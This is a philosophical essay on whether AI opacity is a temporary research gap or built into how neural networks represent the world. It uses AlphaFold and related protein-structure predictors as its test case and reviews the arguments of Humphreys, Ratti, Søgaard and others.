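# Whether the opacity of AI systems is temporary or built into how they represent, with protein-structure prediction as the test case

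## What opacity is, what the two views claim, and how AI predicts protein structures

An AI system is opaque to a person who does not know the parts of its workings that matter for its answers. The idea comes from the philosophy of computer simulation, and philosophers now apply it mostly to neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from examples. One much-discussed case is AlphaFold, a family of neural networks from the company DeepMind. AlphaFold takes the chain of chemical units that makes up a protein and predicts the three-dimensional shape into which it folds, typically to within about the radius of an atom. DeepMind released the second version to the public, so anyone with a suitable computer can run it, stop it at any point and print every number it holds. But in Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved*, an interviewer asked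 Demis Hassabis, who headed the company, for a simple account of how AlphaFold works, and he answered, "we don't know a lot of things for sure."

That answer does not settle whether the missing knowledge is only temporarily missing. One view is that such systems are opaque because research has not yet explained them. A rival view is that some systems represent the world in ways no person could follow step by step, however long the research continues. To compare these views, we need a few facts about networks, a definition of opacity, and an outline of what a protein-structure predictor does between its input and its output.

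### Networks, internal states and features

A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations. The program turns its input into a list of numbers, multiplies them by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function, and passes the new list to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. During training, the program repeatedly compares its outputs with known answers and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. People choose how the layers are arranged and how error is measured, but they don't choose the weights.

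John Jumper led the AlphaFold team and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis for this work. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026), he distinguished the algorithm engineers program from the algorithm that training produces. His team knew, for instance, that the bond between neighbouring units of a protein chain is about 1.3 ångströms long (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), but left that fact out of the code because the model would learn it from the data anyway. Opacity concerns the algorithm that training produces, since the engineers know the programmed one completely.

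The list of numbers that one layer hands to the next is an internal state. A feature is a property that internal states encode, often as a direction in the space of possible states. Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Two Stages of Folding*, give an example from protein networks. They averaged a network's internal states at all the positively charged units of a set of proteins, averaged them again at the negatively charged ones, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length one:

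v = (s̄₊ − s̄₋) / ‖s̄₊ − s̄₋‖

Here s̄₊ and s̄₋ are the two averages, and v is the "charge direction". Measuring how far a new unit's internal state lies along v gives a reading of its charge. Lu and colleagues found that this measurement separates positive from negative units well. This is expected, because the input includes each unit's identity. The example shows what a feature looks like but does not yet show whether the network uses it.

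Most features are encoded in a distributed representation, in which each item is spread over several units and each unit helps to represent several items. Suppose that an internal state has only two numbers, x and y, and that training has led the network to encode charge *a* and oiliness *b* as x = a + b and y = a − b. Neither number alone stands for charge or oiliness. Scientific models, by contrast, mostly have one variable for each thing in the world that they describe, as Ratti (2026) points out in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. In this example, half the sum of x and y gives the charge exactly, so being distributed does not by itself make a representation unreadable. But each state in a real network has hundreds or thousands of numbers, and nobody supplies the formula for recovering the features from them.

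### Opaque to whom, and when

Most of the later debate starts from the definitions in Humphreys (2008), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a knower X at time t if and only if X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements" of it. It is *essentially* opaque to X when X's nature makes it impossible for X ever to know them all.

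Both definitions make opacity relative to a particular knower. Humphreys illustrates this with a mathematical proof, in which one reader needs to see a step that another finds too trivial to count. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* describes an older case from the French Revolution, when teams of human calculators produced huge mathematical tables. The process was opaque to the calculators, who each needed to grasp only their own operation, but transparent to the mathematician in charge, who could survey the whole.

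Plain opacity is also relative to a time, and ends when someone works out the missing elements. The definition of essential opacity has no explicit *t*, but it still depends on time because it uses the word "impossible", and what a human being can know depends on the mathematics and instruments of the period. Humphreys partly concedes this. He considers models whose equations people can currently solve only by brute computation, and allows that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions. One could reply that an exact solution would replace the old computation without making it any less opaque. This matters for AlphaFold, because if biologists found a theory of protein folding, they might no longer need the network and still not know how it works.

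Opacity also depends on what tools X may use. Humphreys based his case on speed and quantity. He argued that no human or group of humans can in practice go through all the operations of a large simulation. That is certainly true of a person with pencil and paper, but a person with software that searches a network's internal states for patterns is in a different position. A claim of permanent opacity is interesting only if it holds for people with the best tools they could build.

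The phrase "epistemically relevant elements" also creates a dilemma, as Beisbart (2021) argues in *Opacity thought through*. If we divide a computation into large pieces, each is clearly relevant, but there are few enough for a scientist to know them all, so the process is not opaque. If we divide it into single additions, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Either way, the definition fails to capture the opacity that Humphreys wanted. Beisbart prefers to call a method opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

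AlphaFold is transparent at the coarsest level of description, since the sequence of its modules is easy to learn. At the finest level, no one will ever check its calculations by hand, but this worries few people, since the same is true of a weather forecast. The dispute is about whether, between these levels, there is a set of parts few enough to hold in mind and detailed enough to explain its predictions.

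### The temporary-gap view and the inherent-opacity view

The temporary-gap view says that there is such a set of parts and that research will find it. Its best argument is that researchers have far more access to a network than neuroscientists have to a living brain, where they can record from only a small fraction of the cells. Researchers can read every number in a network, run the same input a thousand times, and change a single value while holding everything else fixed. On this view, no physical barrier prevents them from understanding the network, and the analysis they still lack will accumulate with further research.

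Protein structures were also hard to interpret at first. When John Kendrew and his colleagues described the structure of the protein myoglobin in 1958, they remarked on how complicated and irregular it was. Richard Feynman later called it a sad aspect of such discoveries that "we cannot see anything from the pattern". Biologists now describe folds using a few recurring motifs, and explain much of how proteins pack together by the tendency of their oily parts to avoid water. Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021) retell this history in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* and set out an optimistic position that researchers will likewise learn to match the mathematical objects inside a network with physical ones. They expected this to take better tools and perhaps some automation.

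On the temporary-gap view, the loose words people use to describe AI systems are placeholders. Hassabis told Scientific American that AlphaFold "sort of knows" what is plausible and agreed that it learns about nature "in an intuitive sense". A finished account would replace "knows" and "intuitive" with named quantities and operations.

Defenders of the inherent-opacity view can accept that we have access to a network's internal states but deny that this leads to understanding. Training only reduces error, so nothing pushes a network to represent quantities people have names for, or to develop parts with separate jobs. If a tangled arrangement predicts slightly better than a tidy one, training will favour it. In later work, Humphreys made a related argument about what he called representational opacity, meaning opacity about what a network's internal states stand for.

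The complexity of protein folding may add to the opacity. Bouatta and colleagues also describe a pessimistic position, on which each fold results from innumerable interactions among all the protein's atoms and is far too complicated for the sort of generalisation that people call understanding. If so, a network that predicts folds well may owe its accuracy to a vast number of specific details, and a faithful account of the network would have to list them. This does not necessarily follow, because a predictor can exploit regularities in known structures and in the evolutionary record without reproducing the physics, and those regularities may be much simpler than the physics. Bouatta and colleagues thought the future would very likely contain something of both positions.

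The inherent-opacity view is about only some AI systems, so a complete explanation of one network would not refute it. But the temporary-gap view, in its full form, is about all of them, and would be refuted by a single system proven to be inherently opaque. Present ignorance does not favor either view, because we would expect it under both.

### Three readings of "cannot be decomposed into explicit steps"

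Much of the disagreement turns on a phrase that can mean at least three things.

A network is a program, and a program is a list of steps. This rules out the first reading of opacity, the no-steps reading, on which the network reaches its answer without steps, by something like a flash of insight. Hassabis counts 32 component algorithms in AlphaFold 2, and *Toward the appropriate interpretation of Alphafold2* estimates that writing the system out step by step would take hundreds of pages. That description would still be finite and entirely explicit.

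On a second reading, the no-shortcut reading, no description much shorter than the full computation is accurate. In a telephone directory, similarly, each entry is clear, but there is no rule for working out the numbers. The reading is definite only once we specify how short the description must be, how closely it must match the network, and on which inputs. Jumper's description, "AlphaFold works by successive geometric refinement", does describe the system and is short enough to remember, but it would not help anyone predict the shape of a particular protein. Longer descriptions can be more accurate, but on the no-shortcut reading, accuracy stays poor until the description is nearly as long as the computation.

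A third reading, the no-concept reading, is that the parts of the computation match no concept that people have or could learn. Even a short computation could be opaque in this sense, since a network might follow a brief rule stated in terms of a quantity that means nothing to us. But people can learn concepts they don't yet have. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg as saying that a complete record of every molecule in a glass of water would give you "a mountain of computer tape", in which you would have no way of recognising turbulence, entropy or temperature. Physicists once lacked the concept of entropy, but they invented it, and students now learn it in a few weeks. Finding that a network's features match no existing concept would therefore show that people lack the concepts, but not that they couldn't learn them.

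The no-shortcut and no-concept readings can each be true without the other, but Jumper's standard for understanding involves both. He distinguishes understanding from prediction and control, and says that to understand something is to have a set of facts small enough to fit on an index card that one person can give to another, who can then use it to make predictions. The card has to be small, which is impossible on the no-shortcut reading, and its contents have to make sense to the person who receives it, which is impossible on the no-concept reading. Evidence from experiments on networks should be judged against these two claims. An index card is a demanding standard, though. Much respectable science fills a textbook, and most people would count a network as decomposed if a faithful description of it fit in one textbook.

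### Amino acids, helices, hairpins and contacts

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 common kinds. Biologists write each kind as a letter, so a protein's sequence is a string of letters, and they call each link in the chain a residue. The kinds differ chemically. For example, lysine carries a positive charge, glutamate carries a negative charge, and leucine is oily and tends to end up inside the folded protein, away from water.

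The chain folds into a compact shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Christian Anfinsen's 1961 refolding experiment showed that the sequence encodes the folded structure, with some important exceptions. It is harder to explain how. According to Bouatta and colleagues, a chain of 100 residues that sampled shapes at random would need about 10⁵² years to find the right one, yet most simple proteins fold in milliseconds to seconds. Measuring one structure in the laboratory takes roughly a year of work and $100,000, by Jumper's estimate.

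Two local patterns are common in proteins. In an alpha helix, the chain coils like a spring, and each turn bonds to the next. In a beta hairpin, the chain runs straight, makes a tight turn and runs back alongside itself, and the two strands bond across the gap. A helix depends on residues close together along the chain, whereas a hairpin requires two separate strands to line up. Opposite charges facing each other across the gap can help hold the strands in place. Lu and colleagues chose hairpins for their experiments because they are among the simplest patterns that require this kind of alignment.

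Two residues are in contact when they are close together in space, even if they are far apart along the chain. Lu and colleagues use a limit of 8 ångströms between the residues' central carbon atoms. A contact map is a table that marks every pair of residues in contact. Contacts between distant parts of the chain do the most to determine the protein's overall shape.

### From sequence to shape

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) introduced AlphaFold 2, and most later structure predictors follow its general plan.

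AlphaFold 2 begins with the protein's sequence, searches databases for related sequences from other organisms, and lines them up in a table called a multiple sequence alignment. The alignment contains indirect evidence about shape. For example, if residue 20 has switched from a positive to a negative charge in some species, and residue 75 has switched the opposite way in the same species, the two residues probably touch, so a change in one required a change in the other. Earlier programs reduced the alignment to statistics about such paired changes before any learning began, whereas AlphaFold 2 takes the raw alignment as input. It can also use known structures of similar proteins as templates.

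Next comes the folding trunk, a stack of 48 blocks that have the same layout and different weights. The trunk maintains two sets of internal states. The sequence representation, s, holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each residue, or in AlphaFold 2 for each residue of each aligned sequence. The pair representation, z, holds a vector for every pair of residues. A protein with 300 residues thus has 90,000 pair vectors, and every block revises all of them. In symbols, block k computes

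(s⁽ᵏ⁾, z⁽ᵏ⁾) = g⁽ᵏ⁾(s⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, z⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾), for k = 1 to 48.

Lu and colleagues lay out what happens inside a block of ESMFold, a related model with a somewhat simpler trunk. The block first updates the sequence representation by attention, an operation in which each residue gathers information from the others in proportion to a score. The score between residues i and j is

Aᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ)/√d + β(zᵢⱼ),

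where qᵢ and kⱼ are vectors computed from the two residues' current states, d is their length, and β(zᵢⱼ) is a single number computed from the pair vector. Through that last term the pair representation influences which residues exchange information. The block then sends information the other way. For each pair it computes two vectors, u from residue i and v from residue j, multiplies them entry by entry, also subtracts one from the other, and uses the results to revise zᵢⱼ. Last, it adjusts each pair vector in the light of triangles. The vector for i and j changes according to the vectors for i and k and for k and j, for every third residue k. The geometry behind this is elementary. If i lies 5 ångströms from k, and k lies 5 ångströms from j, then i and j cannot be more than 10 ångströms apart.

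The opacity begins here, because the formulas specify exactly how zᵢⱼ changes but not what its numbers represent. Training determined what they represent, and researchers had to run experiments on the internal states to find that early blocks write chemical information such as charge into the pair representation, while late blocks build up information about distances.

The structure module, which Jumper calls a "geometrization engine", turns the result into coordinates. It receives a vector for every *pair* of residues and finds the positions for individual residues that best fit all the vectors. It starts with every residue at a single point, then moves each one as a free rigid piece, at first ignoring that the pieces form a chain. It does this because a chain with hundreds of joints is awkward to adjust, while loose pieces can settle in four to eight rounds. The module's arithmetic accounts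 for the fact that rotating a protein does not change its shape.

AlphaFold 2 then feeds its outputs back in as inputs and runs the network again, normally three times, in a process called recycling. Jumper's explanation is that a network with a fixed number of layers does the same amount of work on easy and hard problems, and that more layers would have helped but the processors had run out of memory.

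Along with the coordinates, the program produces a confidence score for each residue, called the predicted local distance difference test, or pLDDT. It estimates how well the distances around that residue would agree with those in the true structure. *MoDAFold*, a paper on predicting the structures of mutant proteins, explains that the scale runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better. For a human growth-factor receptor, Bouatta and colleagues show high confidence within each compact section of the protein and very low confidence along the loose stretches that connect them. Hassabis said the team added the score so that biologists could tell which parts of a prediction to rely on "without needing to understand anything about the machine learning". The score does not show why the network made a prediction, so a user can trust a residue with a score of 95 while knowing nothing about how the network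 placed it.

The engineers tested which components mattered by removing one at a time and retraining. By Jumper's account, AlphaFold 2 scored about 30 points higher than its predecessor on a 100-point accuracy scale, and removing the structure module's much-praised geometric attention lowered the score by only two or two and a half points. Nearly all the single removals had small effects, but removing both that attention and recycling made accuracy collapse. Jumper's explanation is that the team had solved most problems in two ways, so either solution could compensate for the loss of the other. In the slides for his Nobel lecture (Nobel Prize, 2024), he asked which parts mattered and answered "All of it". These tests concern the programmed components, not the learned computation, but the same problem could also arise in studying the learned computation, since removing one part at a time can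 make every part look dispensable when their functions overlap.

Researchers who want to look inside such systems have worked largely with three relatives of AlphaFold.

| Model | Input | Trunk | Traffic between the two representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFold | Aligned related sequences | 48 blocks, as in AlphaFold 2 | Both directions in every block |
| ESMFold | One sequence, processed by a language model | 48 simplified blocks | Both directions in every block |
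| Boltz-1 | Aligned related sequences | A short alignment module, then 48 blocks | Sequence to pair in the alignment module only; pair to sequence afterwards |

OpenFold is a faithful reimplementation of AlphaFold 2. Instead of searching for related sequences, ESMFold uses ESM-2, a language model trained to fill in hidden amino acids in over 65 million protein sequences. According to *Cutting-edge deep-learning based tools for metagenomic research*, ESMFold is less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but 10 to 100 times faster. Boltz-1 follows the design of AlphaFold 3, which also handles drugs and other non-protein molecules and produces coordinates by diffusion, the gradual removal of noise from a random starting arrangement. Because the three programs differ, an internal organisation found in all of them is less likely to be an accident of one program's design.

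### CASP14 and the choice of a test case

Every two years, the organisers of a competition called CASP give research groups the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have recently determined but not yet published. The groups send in predictions, and assessors compare them with the measured structures. The main measure, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of residues in the right place. A score around 70 means the overall layout is correct, a score around 90 means the atomic details are also correct, and a score above 95 means the prediction is as good as an experiment.

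Bouatta and colleagues report that in 2016 the best median score for the hardest category, proteins with no detectable relative among known structures, was about 40. The first AlphaFold reached 58.9 at the next round. At CASP14, in 2020, AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in that category and 92.4 over all categories. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* gives its summed ranking score in the competition as 244.0, against 92.1 for the runner-up. AlphaFold 2 did badly on five of roughly 100 targets. Three were components of larger complexes, which the program had not learned to predict. Laboratories had determined the other two by magnetic resonance, which may be less accurate than X-ray crystallography. The organisers declared the problem essentially solved, and DeepMind later published more than 200 million predicted structures.

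An astronomer who predicts that Halley's comet will return in 2061 can state the law from which the date follows. The preprint *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* uses the same comparison to stress that AlphaFold's predictions came with no such law. AlphaFold's designers built in some chemistry and geometry, but they could not build in a general principle of folding because nobody has one, and the network's success has not led anyone to one since. The preprint calls AlphaFold's knowledge strongly opaque, meaning that no human knows the principle behind the predictions or has any way to get at it. It is fair to say that no human knows the principle, but the preprint's argument starts by assuming that no human has any way to get at it, which is the point on which the temporary-gap and inherent-opacity views disagree.

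Structure predictors also suit a test of that assumption because a protein has a measurable shape, and biophysics has well-defined quantities, such as charge, distance and contact, that researchers can look for in a network's internal states. With a language model, it is often unclear what the right answer would be or which concepts a good explanation should use. Familiar concepts are therefore most likely to turn up in structure predictors, so failing to find them there would be more informative about networks trained on vaguer tasks than finding them would be. These programs learned mostly from proteins in crystals, and they predict the finished structure without simulating the motion by which a chain folds. Even a full account of how AlphaFold gets from sequence to shape might therefore not explain how a protein does it.

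## Philosophical arguments about permanently opaque representations

The philosopher Paul Humphreys came closest to supplying an argument that people can never find out what a network's internal states stand for. His definition of essential opacity was about simulations, where the obstacle is the number of steps. Alvarado and Humphreys (2017) described a different obstacle in *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity*, an essay on the economic and cultural effects of big data. Nobody assigns a meaning to the numbers inside a trained network, so a person could follow every step and still not know what the steps were about. The programmers of a simulation at least know what its variables stand for, because they wrote the equations. Humphreys returned to this problem in papers from 2020 and 2021, and Ratti has combined the remarks into one argument.

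### From "unknown" to "unknowable"

Set out as premises and conclusions, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. People design a network's architecture, but training constructs its internal representations.
2. These representations are implicit, which means that people can find out what they refer to only by some further inference or transformation.
3. They are also distributed, so no single unit stands for a single item.
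4. Often, nobody knows how to make the required inferences.
5. Some of the representations have features that match no familiar concept in human language.
6. Therefore, nobody now knows what some of these representations stand for.
7. Therefore, some of them may be permanently unknowable.

Ratti uses an example from psychiatry to show how training can replace people's choice of representation. A psychiatrist who helps build a program for reading brain scans can have it measure the thickness of the cortex, and everyone will know what that number means. A network that learns from the raw scans makes its own measurements, which may correspond to nothing in a psychiatry textbook. AlphaFold 2 took a step in the same direction by using raw alignments as input instead of statistics that people had chosen.

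It is plausible that nobody now knows what the representations in at least some networks stand for. The problem is the argument's last step, from what people don't know to what they can't know. Alvarado and Humphreys were cautious about this step, writing only that we face the question of whether some representations are "permanently unknowable". Humphreys later wrote of aspects of reality "to which humans are not accustomed, and perhaps not even able to interpret". This possibility is hard to dispute, since anything unknown might turn out to be unknowable. But on the inherent-opacity view, some representations *are* beyond us, and that claim needs a further premise connecting present ignorance with a limit on human beings.

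That premise can't be that we lack a method for reading the representations. Until 1952 nobody could read Linear B, a script on clay tablets from Bronze Age Greece. Its signs were implicit in Humphreys's sense, because people could reach their meaning only by an inference that no one knew how to make. Then Michael Ventris worked out the inference. The two-number example of charge and oiliness showed that the premise can't be that the representations are distributed, either.

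Linear B, though, turned out to be Greek, and its scribes wrote about familiar things such as sheep and olive oil, whereas a network might represent things for which we have no words. But people can know what another creature's internal state represents without sharing it. Bees see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that are invisible to us, and biologists know this because they can photograph the petals through an ultraviolet filter and test how bees respond. We would be unable to understand a network's feature this way only if every adequate account of what it tracks were too long to take in, such as a list of a million exceptions. The obstacle would then be the length of the account rather than the lack of a concept, so the no-concept reading, if it is supposed to hold permanently, seems to depend on the no-shortcut reading.

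*Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity* (2022) suggests a better candidate for the missing premise. Semantic opacity occurs when translating a model's output into scientific concepts requires theoretical assumptions about the very domain the model is meant to explain. If a folding network had found an unknown principle of folding, for example, biologists might need to know the principle already to recognise it. This problem is circular, and software for explaining networks may not solve it. But scientists have overcome similar problems. In the 1840s Victor Regnault had no theory of heat good enough to determine which kind of thermometer was right, so he looked for a kind whose readings agreed with one another when he varied its construction. The problem is also only partly circular for proteins, since biophysicists already have many of the concepts they would need.

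Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, identifies a source of opacity unrelated to complexity. Someone who builds a physical model chooses each part because it resembles part of the thing modelled. A computer can model almost anything with the same few elementary operations, so the operations themselves don't resemble anything, and one has to look for the meaning at a higher level. Greif is right about single multiplications, but combinations of them can have meaning, just as words stand for things even though their letters don't. The charge direction in ESMFold, for example, has a meaning that no single multiplication has.

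Greif also holds that whether opacity is essential depends on the knower's realistic means of overcoming it, which can change. The philosopher Eric Schliesser went further in a 2026 post on Crooked Timber. He described the ignorance as pragmatic, a trade-off between the benefit of an output and the effort of inspecting how it came about, though he allowed that it might instead lie in the nature of things. If it is pragmatic, calling a network permanently opaque means predicting that inspecting it will always take more effort than it is worth.

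Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, contrasts language models with aircraft, whose flight recorders and wreckage let investigators trace a crash to its cause. He argues that investigators may never be confident which of a language model's internal states led to a bad output. But when a reader suggested that no auditor could ever trace such outputs, Schliesser replied that he did not want to rule out future developments that would make the steps behind them more auditable.

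### What a network learns, as distinct from how

In *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, Boge distinguishes not knowing how a network works and learns from not knowing *what* it learns, the information it extracts from its data. Users of a large simulation may also not know how it reached a result, but Boge thinks that opacity about what a system has learned is new with AI. Programmers write the equations for air and heat into a climate simulation, whereas nobody tells a network which patterns in its data to use.

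His example is an experiment by the physicists Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek. They trained networks to tell whether data from particle collisions contained signs of a hypothetical new particle. To find out which physical quantities the networks relied on, they reweighted the data so that a chosen quantity no longer differed between the two classes, then measured how much worse the networks did. For one version of the particle, removing information about its mass was enough to ruin the network's performance. For another version, the network still did somewhat better than chance without the mass information, and fell to chance when they also removed a quantity related to the angles at which particles flew off.

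This is good evidence that opacity about what a network has learned can be temporary. The drop to guesswork is especially informative because it means the network had no other useful information. But physicists already had a list of quantities to try, and the data came from simulations whose contents they knew. Researchers can't run this test for a pattern nobody has thought of, because they wouldn't know what to remove.

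The experiment also did not reduce representational opacity. Chang and colleagues learned which information mattered without looking at any internal state, so they did not learn where or how the network represented the mass. Conversely, as Greif points out, someone might trace a network's arithmetic in detail and still be unable to say what the network represents. Anyone who claims that a folding model is opaque therefore has to specify what people don't know about it.

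### Opaque to people or to everyone

Boge and Paul Grünke added a level beyond essential opacity. A process is *fundamentally* opaque if no one can know all its relevant elements. They concluded that both levels can occur without AI.

The inherent-opacity view does not need fundamental opacity, which would be hard to defend for a trained network. A being with unlimited memory and patience could run AlphaFold on every possible protein sequence up to a given length, change each weight in turn and compare all the results. A person's inability to understand the network would therefore come from human limits. If two different accounts of what an internal state stands for fitted everything equally well, there would be no hidden fact about which was right, so the being would not be ignorant of anything. But even an unlimited being might be unable to reconstruct how the final weights came about if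 nobody recorded the starting weights or the order of the training examples.

Boge and Grünke also separated two sources of opacity, complexity and method, using measuring instruments in high-energy physics as their example. Manufacturers only partly know how their own components behave, often from tests and practical experience, and combining components from several manufacturers adds uncertainty about how they interact. This can happen with few parts, so the opacity comes from the method of measurement and not just from complexity. Boge thinks networks are similar. He writes that even in a fairly small network that someone could inspect completely, "it is not initially clear" what individual units contribute.

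The word "initially" matters because the physicists in the case study keep re-evaluating the uncertainties in their instruments and reduce them where they can. Work can therefore reduce opacity that comes with a method, just as it can reduce opacity from complexity.

### Size, and the order of the training data

The philosopher and computer scientist Anders Søgaard puts nearly all the weight on size. He distinguishes inference opacity, in which experts can't say upon inspection why a network in general gives the outputs it does, from training opacity, in which they can't say how the training data produced the network's weights. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, list the five features of networks that he considered as possible causes:

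- size;
- continuity, meaning that the network passes on continuous values and not just yes or no;
- nonlinearity, meaning that outputs don't change in proportion to inputs;
- instrumentality, meaning that the weights have no assigned meaning;
- incrementality, meaning that training adjusts the weights a little at a time, on one small batch of data after another.

Søgaard tests each of these features by adding it to a model that people already find transparent and seeing whether the model becomes opaque. A small decision tree, which reaches a verdict through a series of questions, is nonlinear but easy to follow, so nonlinearity is not enough to cause opacity. Nobody could follow a tree with a million questions. Søgaard concludes that, of the five features, only size is sufficient for inference opacity. For training opacity, the sufficient feature is incrementality, unless the procedure guarantees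 the same result whatever the order of the data. Even a network with two weights can have this kind of opacity, because thousands of examples may have adjusted each weight in an order that nobody recorded.

How one measures size matters here. A model that adds up a million measurements with equal weights has a million parameters but can be described in one sentence. People can't understand a large number of parameters with no pattern to them, and the parameter count doesn't show whether there is a pattern. Søgaard treats the cure for inference opacity as a kind of summarising, in which a shorter account is easier to grasp but less faithful to the original. His diagnosis thus leads back to the no-shortcut reading, since whether the cure works depends on how much accuracy a network's best short summary loses.

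Opacity under his definition also need not be permanent, because an expert who can't explain a network upon inspection might explain it after a year's work with good software. Søgaard knows of no small model with inference opacity, and Boge's small networks are a counterexample only if they stay unclear after people have studied them.

### Whether the learning process must stay opaque

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, make the most recent case for a kind of opacity that research might not remove. By learning opacity they mean a lack of understanding of how a network's weights change during training, and of the phenomena that appear along the way. They point out that researchers have complete access to this process. The rule for updating each weight is short:

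wᵢ⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ = wᵢ⁽ⁿ⁾ − ε · ∂L/∂wᵢ

Here wᵢ⁽ⁿ⁾ is the weight's value at step n, L is the error on the current example, and ε is a small number that sets the step size. The derivative measures how the error would change if that weight changed slightly. Researchers can print all of these values and still not understand what training does, so Stein and Raidl look for the cause of the opacity in the training process itself, which they compare with complex systems in nature.

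Training, like such systems, is sensitive to its starting point. One example of this sensitivity is a simple rule from population biology, in which each generation's size x gives the next as 4x(1 − x). Starting at 0.51, the rule gives about 0.53 after ten generations, but starting at 0.52, it gives about 0.996. In networks, the recipe for choosing the initial weights matters most. Researchers usually draw the weights at random from some distribution, and in one experiment, changing that distribution's parameters altered the error on new examples by up to 12 percentage points. In another, a network learned its task with one recipe and failed to learn at all with a different one.

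Training also involves feedback. The derivative for each weight depends on the current values of all the others, so each update changes the derivatives for the next step. Researchers therefore struggle to find a useful formula for how a realistic network's weights change during training, and have to rely on experiments and statistics.

Finally, the result depends on the training data and their order. Stein and Raidl cite a study in which changing a single training image, too slightly for a person to see, flipped a network's answers on 16 of 30 test images. They argue that removing any of these properties would change how networks learn, and conclude that some sources of opacity "may be irreducible".

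That conclusion goes beyond the argument, because we might still be able to learn the effects of irreducible properties. Nobody can predict the weather on a given day next year, because small disturbances grow, but meteorologists understand how storms form. Similarly, Stein and Raidl point out that no one can write a tractable formula for every hunt by every fox, yet the Lotka–Volterra equations describe how populations of predators and prey rise and fall together. They recommend this approach, called coarse-graining, as a promising way to study networks. It describes a system by a few large-scale quantities instead of all its parts.

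Learning opacity is also only indirectly relevant to what a finished network represents. Two networks with identical weights are equally easy or hard to interpret, even if one got its weights through long training and the other got them by chance. Stein and Raidl expect that a better understanding of training would help to explain the trained network. They may be right, but the network could be understood without it. For protein models, the practical question is whether separate training runs produce the same features. If they do, sensitivity to the starting weights is no great obstacle to a general account.

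### Whether we already understand networks

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, deny that anything is missing, which both sides have accepted so far. They object to extending mysterianism, the view that people can't understand the human mind, to machines that people built. They argue that we know how networks are put together, what they are for, and that their task is to map inputs to target outputs. They also say that "understanding" is not a technical term in claims that networks are mysterious, and that the word helps to sell AI. Experts, they point out, grasp many systems that behave in ways we can't predict or control, including pendulums and databases.

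A system can be unpredictable without being mysterious. A double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another, obeys equations that a physics student can write down, but its motion soon becomes impossible to predict. Complete knowledge of the parts also rules out anything magical in the whole.

But their list leaves out the algorithm, which lies between a network's purpose and its arithmetic. Suppose two programs predict protein shapes equally well on every protein biologists have tried. One retrieves the most similar structure from a large store of examples, while the other applies general regularities about which residues end up next to each other. Both have the same purpose and consist of multiplications and additions. But they would go wrong on different proteins, so a biologist would need to know which program made a prediction to judge when to distrust it. Greif's point about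 elementary operations applies here too. The same operations can make up very different procedures, so we can't tell which procedure a network has learned just by knowing its operations.

A network with far fewer weights than there are numbers in its training data can't simply store the data. It has to condense it, and how it does so is part of how the network works. This counts against a reply one could make on behalf of Guest and colleagues, that we understand the machine and are ignorant only of the data it has absorbed.

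Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes the transparency of an algorithm from the transparency of the code that implements it and of a particular run on particular hardware and data. Researchers have AlphaFold 2's code and can record a run, but they do not know the algorithm that training produced. This is compatible with the view that the gap is temporary, and it does not support the claim that the algorithm is beyond human understanding. If people draw that conclusion from it anyway, Guest and colleagues have reason to complain, and the same mistake leads from "unknown" to "unknowable" in the argument about representations.

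### Opacity and the aims of science

Humphreys concluded from opacity that computers could push people out of the centre of science. Ratti replies that opacity obstructs only some scientific goals, and uses cancer genomics as his case. One goal in that field is to explain a cancer by its mechanism, which requires identifying the biological parts involved and how they are organised. To get such an explanation from a machine-learning model, biologists would have to match the model's components and their relations with biological ones. Ratti calls this "an impossible task", because models perform better as they take in more features, while a mechanism becomes harder to grasp the more parts it has.

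Another goal is to sort tumours into molecular types. Biologists can compare the model's classes with clinical and laboratory measurements without knowing how its components relate to genes. People also keep control over many other decisions, such as which data to use, which problem to work on, and whether it is worse to miss a tumour or to raise a false alarm.

This is a good answer to the fear that scientists will lose all control. But it does not make the representations easier to read, and Ratti is more pessimistic about explanation than Humphreys was, since he says "impossible" where Humphreys said "perhaps". His reason is the size of the models, so the doubt about Søgaard's argument applies here too, because a large model may have a small summary that biologists can use. Ratti also sees a danger in the division he describes. Scientists who rely on tools that classify well but explain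 badly may come to value prediction over mechanism, and they would then stop seeking the mechanistic explanations that opacity had obstructed.

Eamon Duede similarly argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) that opacity matters when a network's output has to justify a conclusion, and much less when it only suggests what to investigate next. Doboszewski and Elder hold that astronomers can establish that an opaque method is reliable without examining its internal workings if other methods give independent checks. Biologists have such checks for predicted structures because they can measure the protein's structure. But checking the predicted shape doesn't show why the protein folds that way or how the network's internal states contributed to the correct prediction.

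### What evidence can decide and what depends on "understand"

Researchers can investigate several of these disputes experimentally. They can look for the inferences that Humphreys said were unknown, and test a proposed reading of an internal state by using it to predict what the network will do. They can also study small networks long enough to see whether Boge's initial unclarity goes away, and train the same network many times to see how much the starting weights affect its features.

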